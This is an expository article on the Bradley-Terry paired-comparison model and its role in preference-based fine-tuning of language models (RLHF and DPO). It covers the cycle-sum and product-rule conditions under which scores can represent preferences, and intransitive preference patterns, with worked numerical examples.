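# Which preferences the Bradley-Terry model can represent, and what this means for preference-based fine-tuning

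## How choices between two responses become a training signal

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item in a group a single numerical score, and the difference between two items' scores determines how often one beats the other. Statisticians developed it for chess tournaments and taste tests. In the last decade, AI researchers have used it to train neural networks on human judgments, and most methods for fine-tuning language models on preferences now assume it.

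Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. It aims to make the model more useful or better behaved. People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write or define one, so developers ask them to choose between answers. The model writes two *responses* to a *prompt* (the text a user gives it, such as a question or an article to summarise), and a person, called a *labeller*, picks the better one. The choice is recorded as a *pairwise label*, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some developers use another language model as the labeller.

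Such labels cannot train a network directly, because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a quantity that small changes in the network's parameters can raise or lower. The Bradley-Terry model provides such a quantity.

### Why people compare and do not grade

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommends comparison for experiments that have no natural measuring scale, although asking for a mark out of ten would seem simpler because it yields a score at once. Bradley came to the subject through food testing, where tasters find it easier to judge a few samples at a time and tire less.

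Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute score. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a related test without human graders, training one network on comparisons and another on the true scores from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in size, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better. Comparisons therefore have two advantages: people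 make them more consistently, and on some tasks they are easier for a network to learn from.

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had hired about 40 of them. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of summaries themselves for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so careless contractors are not the explanation. Because there is often no single answer to which response is better, a model of such data has to describe how often people choose each one.

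### Preference probability, odds and log-odds

The *preference probability* p(A over B) is the probability that a labeller chooses response A over response B for the same prompt. The randomness can come from which labeller is drawn, or from the same labeller answering differently on different days. If ties are not allowed, p(A over B) and p(B over A) add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues let labellers declare a tie and counted it as half a choice for each response. If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 73% would correspond to preference probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16.

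Developers rarely observe these probabilities directly. A typical comparison gets only one label, which is like a single toss of a coin with unknown bias. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent only 5% of their queries to five different labellers, to measure agreement.

The *odds* of A over B are p(A over B) divided by p(B over A). A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3, or three to one. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds:

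log-odds(A over B) = log( p(A over B) / (1 − p(A over B)) )

A probability of 0.75 has log-odds of about 1.10, and the reverse comparison, with probability 0.25, has log-odds of about −1.10. An even split has log-odds of 0, and as a probability approaches 1, its log-odds grow without limit. Unlike probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1, log-odds can be any number, so it makes sense to set them equal to a difference of scores.

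### The model

Write r_A for the score of response A and r_B for the score of response B. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

log-odds(A over B) = r_A − r_B

Solving for the probability gives the usual form:

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). It equals 1/2 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r_A − r_B increases.

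Take three responses to one prompt, A with score 2, B with score 1 and C with score 0.

| Comparison | Score difference (log-odds) | Odds | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 |

Adding 10 to every score gives 12, 11 and 10. The differences are still 1, 1 and 2, so the probabilities don't change. In general (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B for any constant c, so the overall level of the scores can't be inferred from choices between responses. But doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the three probabilities to 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, because the difference r_A − r_B is the log-odds of choosing A over B.

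With language models, the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 2 and a piece of code written for a different prompt scores 1, the poem is not necessarily the better response. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by convention, shifting all scores so that their labellers' example answers averaged zero.

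### The loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, if the labeller chooses A, and −log 0.269, or 1.313, if the labeller chooses B. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, about 0.693, for either choice. A confident prediction therefore produces a small loss when the label agrees with it and a large loss when the label disagrees.

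For a dataset of N labelled pairs, the loss is the average:

L(r) = −(1/N) × the sum over all pairs i of log σ( r(x_i, chosen_i) − r(x_i, rejected_i) )

where x_i is the prompt of the i-th pair and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. If the labels are independent draws, minimising L is maximum likelihood estimation: it picks the scores under which the observed labels are most probable.

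If 100 labellers compare the same two responses and 70 choose A, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is also 0.70, which puts A's score 0.847 above B's. Training approaches this gap through gradient updates. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, each comparison changes a response's score in proportion to the observed result minus the predicted one, so an upset changes the scores much more than an expected win does.

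This is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by modeling its log-odds as a weighted sum of inputs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents each comparison as a row of numbers, with +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The weighted sum is then the first response's weight minus the second's, and the fitted weights are the scores. The regression has no constant term, so a response's position in the pair doesn't affect its predicted chance of being chosen.

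A developer trains a neural network to compute the score from the text of the prompt and the response, because there are millions of possible responses, too many to give each its own weight. The network's last layer is usually linear. If the developer froze the other layers, the fit would again be logistic regression, this time on the difference between the network's representations of the two responses. Because one network scores every text, it can also predict choices between responses that no labeller has seen.

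### From chess tournaments to reward models

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a paper on rating chess players from tournaments in which players did not all meet equally often. He gave each player a positive strength u and set the chance that player r defeats player s at u_r / (u_r + u_s). This is the formula above with log u as the score. Zermelo looked for the strengths that made the recorded results most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it, and the paper had little influence for about 25 years.

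Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952. In one of their examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three different diets, and each judged every pair of diets five times. The diet that one judge chose least often was the other's favourite. Bradley and Terry also proposed a test of whether all items are equally good, and in 1954 Bradley added a test of whether the model fits the data. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted. When it didn't, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which swayed the judges whenever such an item was in the pair.

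The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied a justification for the Bradley-Terry model in 1959. Under his choice axiom, when a person picks one item from a set, removing some of the options does not change the ratio between the chances of picking those that remain. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how the model follows from this axiom. The axiom implies that each item has a fixed positive strength and that people pick items in proportion to strength, which for two items is the Bradley-Terry formula. The axiom is a strong assumption. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and an otherwise identical blue bus appears that is as popular as the red one. Under the axiom, the car's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the choice between driving and taking a bus has changed.

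Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which American chess adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation about a decade later, spread the same idea widely. Christiano and colleagues cited the ratings as an analogy when they applied the Bradley-Terry model to deep reinforcement learning. They scored each clip by adding up the rewards a network assigned to its moments. Because human raters make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious, they also assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

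Ziegler and colleagues brought preference-based training to large language models. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, and their loss used Luce's rule for a set of four. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 to 36 of them. This saves reading time, but pairs from a single ranking can never contradict one another, so the method hides any inconsistency the labeller might have shown across separate comparisons.

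### Two ways to train on the loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the loss to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, with a single-number output in place of the layer that predicts words. They then train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of *policy*, written π: a distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

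r(x, y) − β log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) )

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, the fixed model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from producing only one kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

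Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution that relates the best policy to the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this solution to write the score in terms of the policy, as β log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in any comparison. The logarithmic term is called the *implicit reward*. Substituting it for r in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs by gradient descent. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, credits DPO with opening post-training research to groups that had struggled to reproduce the full RLHF pipeline, and describes it as one of several interchangeable optimisers in current practice.

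Both routes assume that a difference in scores lies behind every choice. This assumption is restrictive, as the example with scores 2, 1 and 0 shows. If labellers choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, so the model must predict that they choose A over C 88.1% of the time. Actual labellers might do so 60% of the time, or 97%, or less than half. Which preference probabilities can such scores reproduce?

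## The exact condition for a set of scores to exist

Scores can reproduce a set of preference probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. For three responses, this condition can be checked in a minute with a calculator, and most sets of probabilities don't meet it.

Suppose labellers compare some or all pairs of responses to a single prompt, and every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1, so every log-odds is finite. (Probabilities of 0 or 1 give infinite log-odds and need separate treatment.) The preferences are *representable* if there are scores such that log-odds(A over B) = r_A − r_B for every compared pair.

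### The cycle-sum theorem

A *loop* is a list of responses in which labellers compare each response with the next and the last with the first. Its *cycle sum* is the total of the log-odds in that order. For the loop A, B, C it is

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A)

The last term goes from C back to A, so it equals −log-odds(A over C). Reversing the direction of the loop changes only the sign of the total.

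The Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences if and only if every loop has a cycle sum of zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states this theorem for reward models and notes that the scores are unique up to an additive constant if chains of comparisons link all the responses.

Suppose labellers choose A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.75. The odds are 4 and 3, and the log-odds are 1.386 and 1.099. A cycle sum of zero requires the log-odds of A over C to be 2.485, which means odds of 12 and a probability of 12/13, or about 0.923. Any other probability rules out scores altogether:

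| Probability of A over C | Log-odds of A over C | Cycle sum of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.485 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 1.099 |
| 0.923 | 2.485 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 3.476 | −0.991 |

At 0.8 and at 0.97, a majority still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so the three responses have a consistent ranking, but no scores fit. A larger network would not help. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the obstacle is the use of one score per response, which remains even if the scores can take any value.

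### Proof

One direction is a matter of cancellation. If scores exist, the cycle sum of A, B, C is

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens in a loop of any length.

For the other direction, assume that every cycle sum is zero. The task is to find scores that work. When labellers compare every pair, Wills and colleagues do this in a few lines. Pick any response R as a reference and give each response Y the score

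r_Y = log-odds(Y over R)

with r_R = 0. Now take two other responses, A and B. The loop A, B, R has a cycle sum of zero, so

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over R) + log-odds(R over A) = 0

The middle term is r_B, and the last term is −r_A. Rearranging gives log-odds(A over B) = r_A − r_B, as required. In the example where A is preferred to C with probability 12/13, taking C as the reference gives A a score of 2.485, B a score of 1.099 and C a score of 0. The gap between A and B is 1.386, which equals the log-odds of A over B.

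If labellers skip some pairs, they may never compare A with R directly. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”*, handle this case with a chain of responses from A to R, in which labellers have compared each response with the next. A's score is the sum of the log-odds along the chain. Any two chains from A to R must give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a round trip, which breaks up into loops whose log-odds each sum to zero. If labellers compare A with B, one chain goes from A to B and then on to R, so r_A = log-odds(A over B) + r_B.

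The proof also shows that once R has a score, the chain fixes the score of every other response. If two groups of responses have no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant, and the data do not determine whether the best response in one group would beat the worst in the other. This is the case for responses to different prompts.

A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so nobody can check every loop. Wills and colleagues therefore prove a version for random responses. Suppose three responses are drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The average square of their cycle sum is zero exactly when scores reproduce the preferences, apart from exceptions of probability zero. A response's score is its average log-odds against a random opponent, rather than its log-odds against a single reference response.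 In the earlier example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0. If each of the three responses is equally likely to be the opponent, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, which have the same differences. The paper is about DPO, but this result does not depend on the training method.

Scores can fit the preferences exactly and still not measure quality. Xing considers labellers who respond to quality and also to some other feature, such as a familiar format. If that feature adds a fixed amount to each response's appeal, the amounts enter the log-odds as differences, just as scores do, and these differences sum to zero around every cycle. Suppose A is better than B by 1 on the log-odds scale, but B's format adds 2 more to its appeal than A's does. Labellers will choose B 73% of the time, every cycle sum can be zero, and the fitted scores will put B above A.

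### The product rule

Many texts state the condition for three responses in terms of odds. Taking exponentials turns sums into products:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) = odds(A over C)

Good, a British statistician, proposed this as a principle for rating chess players in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from it. Writing out the odds and clearing fractions gives the *product rule*:

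p(A over B) × p(B over C) × p(C over A) = p(A over C) × p(C over B) × p(B over A)

According to Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, the equation appears without a name in Luce's 1959 book, and the psychologist William Estes seems to have named it a year later. In 1965 Luce and Patrick Suppes proved that the equation is sufficient for a Bradley-Terry model to exist when the data cover every pair.

Each side of the product rule is the probability of a contradiction. If three labellers independently judge the three pairs, their choices can form a cycle in two ways: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model the two cycles are equally likely. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, each has a probability of 6.4%, so about one set of three labels in eight is contradictory even though the model is exactly right. Contradictory labels are therefore evidence against the model only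 if one cycle occurs more often than the other. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.8 for A over B, B over C and A over C, the first cycle has a probability of 0.12 and the reverse 0.04. Their ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is the cycle sum, 1.099.

Hamilton and colleagues also recount a 1983 argument for the rule by Thomas Jech. Suppose A and C never meet, and you can only compare them through B. A counts as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, C counts as the winner if both results are reversed, and any other outcome is inconclusive. With the probabilities above, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and C with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The odds in favour of A are therefore 12 to 1, as the product rule requires. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". His argument gives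 a way to guess how A and C compare when you only know their records against B. But labellers who see A and C side by side may notice differences that neither comparison with B revealed.

Economists know the same equation from currency trading, as *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) explains. If one unit of currency A buys 4 of B, one unit of B buys 3 of C, and one unit of A costs 4 of C, you can turn 4 units of C into 12 by trading through A and B. Traders call this arbitrage. Each currency has a single consistent price exactly when no such round trip makes a profit. The logarithm of the price is the score, and the logarithm of the profit factor, here 3, is the cycle sum.

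### How many conditions there are

With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each has its own log-odds. The scores supply only n − 1 free numbers, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The difference,

n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2

is the number of independent conditions that the log-odds must satisfy when labellers compare every pair.

| Responses | Pairs | Free scores | Independent conditions | Triangles |
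|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 | 161,700 |

If scores exist for ten responses, any nine of the 45 log-odds that link all the responses without forming a loop determine the other 36. For n responses, the share of log-odds that can vary freely is 2/n. If you picked all the probabilities at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that the Bradley-Terry model could represent them would be zero for any n above 2.

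The last column counts the *triangles*, or loops of three responses. When labellers compare every pair, only the triangles need checking, because if all their cycle sums are zero, the cycle sum of every longer loop is zero too. For example, the diagonal between A and C splits the four-response loop A, B, C, D into the triangles A, B, C and A, C, D. The first triangle's cycle sum includes log-odds(C over A), and the second's includes log-odds(A over C). These terms cancel when the two sums are added, leaving the cycle sum of the four-response loop. A loop of k responses splits into k − 2 triangles in the same way.

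Many of the triangles are also redundant. For any fixed response R, the cycle sum of a triangle A, B, C equals the total for the triangles R, A, B, then R, B, C, then R, C, A, because the terms involving R cancel. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that it is therefore enough to check the triangles that contain R. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these, which equals the number of independent conditions, so none can be dropped. For ten responses, this means 36 checks instead of the 120 in the full product rule.

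Small changes in the preference probabilities can break exact agreement, so it is often more useful to know whether a Bradley-Terry model comes close. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable*, give a randomised algorithm that takes a full table of preference probabilities and, with high probability, distinguishes tables that fit the model exactly from tables that no Bradley-Terry model approximates. Its running time does not grow with the number of items.

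### Which loops to check when some pairs are missing

When labellers compare only some of the pairs, checking every triangle is not enough to show that scores exist. Suppose they compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and A with D. These comparisons form a square with no triangles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D with probability 0.75 each, the odds multiply to 27, so scores exist only if A beats D with probability 27/28, or about 0.964. If A beats D 90% of the time, no scores exist, but checking triangles would not reveal this. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar case with six items, where every triangle of compared items is consistent but the outer ring, from A through F and back to A, is not.

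They also show that checking triangles is enough for any loop that can be filled with triangles whose sides are all compared pairs. In the square, adding a comparison of A with C would make this possible. Inconsistencies that triangle checks miss can occur only in loops around a hole, meaning a region that the available triangles do not cover.

For any pattern of comparisons, Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues give a procedure for finding a smallest sufficient set of loops. Look for a loop, write it down, and delete one of its comparisons. Repeat until no loops are left. The loops on the list are the ones to check. If m is the number of compared pairs and k the number of separate groups of responses, the list always has

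m − n + k

entries, whichever loops and comparisons you pick along the way. Ten responses in a single group with 15 compared pairs need six checks.

The comparisons that remain after the deletions form a *spanning tree*, which connects every response in a group without making a loop. To test the preferences, one can compute scores from the tree alone and use them to predict each deleted comparison. The preferences are representable exactly when all these predictions are right. If labellers compare every pair and only the comparisons with R are kept, the test amounts to checking the triangles that include R.

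The same theory covers choices from more than two responses, such as the best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected. The odds of A against B within a set are the chance of choosing A from that set divided by the chance of choosing B, and a loop can pass through several sets. The shortest such loop involves two responses that appear together in two sets, and it sums to zero when their odds are the same in both. Equal odds across sets is the assumption behind the example of the red and blue buses. If all the sets have one response in common, Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues prove that passing these two-response checks is sufficient for scores to exist. Such results matter because, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes, the classical theorems do not apply to most experiments and surveys. One of them requires data on every possible set of options, which researchers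 often cannot collect.

### Comparisons that form no loop

If the comparisons contain no loop, the number of conditions m − n + k is zero, and some set of scores reproduces the probabilities exactly, whatever they are. For example, if labellers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, any two probabilities fit. With one pair of responses per prompt, it is enough to set the gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds.

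*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical preference dataset for language models as one in which each response takes part in a single comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models and the score belongs to the model that wrote the answer. In the data it cites, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. If every pair of models met, those data would have to satisfy 8,256 independent conditions, whereas a typical reward-modelling dataset with one pair per prompt has none to satisfy.

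A dataset without loops is therefore not evidence for the Bradley-Terry model, however well the model fits. The restriction takes effect in two ways, one of which is through further comparisons of the same responses. Splitting a ranking of four to nine responses into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, creates between 3 and 28 independent conditions for each prompt. To test them, developers would also need repeated labels for each pair. With 100 independent labels per pair, the cycle sum of 1.099 in the earlier example would have a standard error of about 0.42, so developers would probably notice it. With ten labels per pair, the standard error would be about 1.3, which is larger than the cycle sum.

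The other way is generalisation. As Sun and colleagues point out, N/2 comparisons are far too few to estimate N separate scores, so a reward model has to rely on features that many responses share. These features can create loops even where the labels contain none.

Suppose three prompts ask for summaries of three similar news articles. Labellers choose a short summary over a medium one 80% of the time for the first article, a medium summary over a long one 75% of the time for the second, and a short summary over a long one 80% of the time for the third. No response appears twice, so separate scores would fit all three comparisons. But if the network represents summaries of the same length alike, it must give each length roughly the same score, up to a constant for each article. The three comparisons then behave like the loop A, B, C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.8, and the network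 can't match all three unless it uses differences between the articles, which may be unrelated to the labellers' choices.

When only a linear last layer is trained, the fit is a logistic regression on differences between representations. Whenever those differences sum to zero over several comparisons, the predicted log-odds must also sum to zero, even if the comparisons come from unrelated prompts.

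Generalisation also matters after training, when the reward model scores responses that no labeller has seen. Its predictions for any three responses to a prompt satisfy the product rule, even if people's choices would not. If labellers never compare A with C, the data can't be used to check the prediction for that pair.

### A condition on how the data arise

The discussion so far starts from a table of preference probabilities, but developers start from a dataset in which each record has a prompt x, a winner and a loser. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask which processes for generating such records produce preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can represent.

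Write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. Among the records that pair y with y′, the share in which y wins is

p(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

so the odds of y over y′ are simply P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y). Pukdee and colleagues show that the preferences are representable if and only if there is a positive function h for which

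P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The score is log h, and h itself is the positive strength in Zermelo's version of the model. This is the cycle-sum condition in another form, since ratios of this kind multiply to 1 around any loop. It is no easier to check, because it still requires the probability of each record and of its reverse.

Their main theorem on representability gives a sufficient condition that a developer can guarantee in advance. Suppose that, once the prompt is given, the winner and the loser are independent draws: the winner from a distribution p+ and the loser from a distribution p−. Then

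P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = ( p+(y) × p−(y′) ) / ( p+(y′) × p−(y) )

where both distributions depend on x. The right-hand side is h(y) / h(y′) with h = p+/p−, so the preferences are representable and the score is

r(x, y) = log( p+(y given x) / p−(y given x) )

Suppose p+ produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and p− produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The ratios of p+ to p− are then 6, 1 and 1/6. A beats B in 6/7 of the records that pair them, B beats C in 6/7, and A beats C in 36/37. The corresponding odds are 6, 6 and 36, which satisfy the product rule because 6 × 6 = 36. Records with the same response as winner and loser don't affect the fit, because the model gives each of them a probability of one half whatever the scores.

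Developers can create this independence by having a strong model write every winner and a weak model write every loser, without asking anyone to compare the two. The resulting data always fit a Bradley-Terry model, but the fit comes from how the developers built the pairs and isn't evidence about human preferences. A response's score measures how much more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak model is. If the strong model writes longer answers, longer answers get higher scores even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

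The converse of the theorem, that representable preferences imply independent winners and losers, does not hold for the dataset at hand. Suppose labellers compare A with B, B with C, and A with C equally often, and choose according to scores of 2, 1 and 0. These preferences are representable by construction, but the winner and the loser are not independent. A wins some comparisons and loses others, so independent draws would sometimes produce A as both winner and loser, but no record pairs A with itself.

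Pukdee and colleagues instead prove that there is another dataset with the same preference probabilities in which winners and losers are independent. Its losers are drawn from any distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability, and its winners are drawn with probability proportional to μ(y) × exp(r(x, y)). Dividing the winner distribution by the loser distribution gives exp(r(x, y)) times a constant, so the logarithm of the ratio recovers the original scores up to a constant. If μ is uniform in the example, each response is the loser a third of the time, and the winner is A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. Among records that pair A with B, A wins with probability 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731, as before.

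The two datasets differ in how often each pair comes up. In the original, each pair makes up a third of the records. In the constructed one, A is compared with B in 30% of records and B with C in 11%, while a third of the records compare a response with itself. Preference probabilities describe only which response wins once a pair has come up. Whether winners and losers are independent also depends on how often each pair comes up, so finding that they are dependent in a dataset does not show that the preferences lack scores. Showing that requires finding a loop whose cycle sum is not zero.

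## Patterns of preference that no scores can reproduce

One person with a sensible way of judging can produce a loop with a non-zero cycle sum, even without careless labelling or disagreement between people. In the worst case, the person's preferences run in a circle, and no scores can describe them. In a milder case, the person ranks the responses clearly, but the strengths of the preferences don't behave like distances between points on a line. In the mildest case, each response has a score, and only the curve that turns score differences into probabilities differs from the one Bradley-Terry assumes.

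### A judge whose preferences run in a circle

Suppose a labeller cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, but looks at only one of them in each comparison and picks it at random. The three responses rank differently on each:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A is more accurate and shorter than B, so the labeller prefers A to B with probability 2/3. B is more accurate and clearer than C, and C is clearer and shorter than A, so the labeller also prefers B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This is a *preference cycle*, as in rock-paper-scissors. The log-odds of each preference is log 2, or 0.693, so the cycle sum is 2.079.

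Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help, because any model where the higher-scoring response wins more than half the time would need r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A, which is impossible. Every ranking of the three responses contradicts at least one majority preference. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a Bradley-Terry reward model on cyclic preferences and found that it did no better than random guessing.

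If the labeller always combined accuracy, clarity and brevity using fixed weights, each response would have a single total, which could serve as its score. The cycle arises because the labeller judges by different standards at different times. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same arithmetic applies to three people who each have one fixed ranking.

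A judge who follows one fixed rule can also produce a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the brighter of two candidates if their IQs differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair differs by only 2 IQ points and experience decides. But the first and third differ by 4 points, so the employer prefers the third to the first. A labeller who chooses the more accurate response unless the difference is small, and then decides on style, could produce the same kind of cycle.

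Tversky produced such cycles in the laboratory with five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for a to 11/24 for e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Eight students made every comparison 20 times. One of them chose each gamble over the next 75% to 85% of the time, taking the larger prize, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The cycle sum around the five gambles is 7.69. Another student described choosing this way and, when asked, did not think it could lead to a cycle but was not sure.

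Tversky had picked these eight from 18 students because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session. The experiment therefore shows that one person can have a stable cycle, but gives little evidence of how common cycles are. A comparison with 36 other students supports the explanation. Thirteen of them showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, which made the steps harder to overlook.

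Preferences between language models can also form a cycle when the judge has a consistent score for every response. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three models each give one of three responses with equal probability. The first model's responses are worth 2, 4 and 9, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 3, 5 and 7. A judge who always picks the response worth more prefers the first model to the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second to the third in five, and the third to the first in five. A leaderboard that gives each model one score can't reproduce this cycle.

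### A clear ranking with the wrong strengths

If the labeller with three attributes looks at accuracy 80% of the time and at clarity and brevity 10% each, the cycle disappears. A now beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.8. A majority ranks the responses A, B, C, but the cycle sum has risen to 3.01. In fact, no choice of weights would make it zero. If the labeller looks at accuracy, clarity and brevity with probabilities a, c and b, the cycle sum is

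log( (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) / (a × b × c) )

which is smallest when the three weights are equal, and even then it is log 8, or 2.079.

The probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 violate *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this rule, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the probability that A beats C must be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. Here A should beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 80% of the time.

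Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, give a short proof that every model with one score per response obeys this rule. The proof assumes only that the probability of choosing a response rises with its own score, falls with its opponent's, and is one half when the two are equal. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then r_A ≥ r_B ≥ r_C. A therefore beats C at least as often as it beats B, because C's score is no higher than B's, and at least as often as B beats C, because A's score is no lower than B's. The proof covers every increasing function of the score difference, including the logistic. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the rule geometrically. When B lies between A and C on a line, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from A to B or from B to C.

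Weaker rules allow more patterns. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, compare three versions using the case where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all of them:

| Rule | Required probability of A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | more than 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 |
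| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 0.857 |

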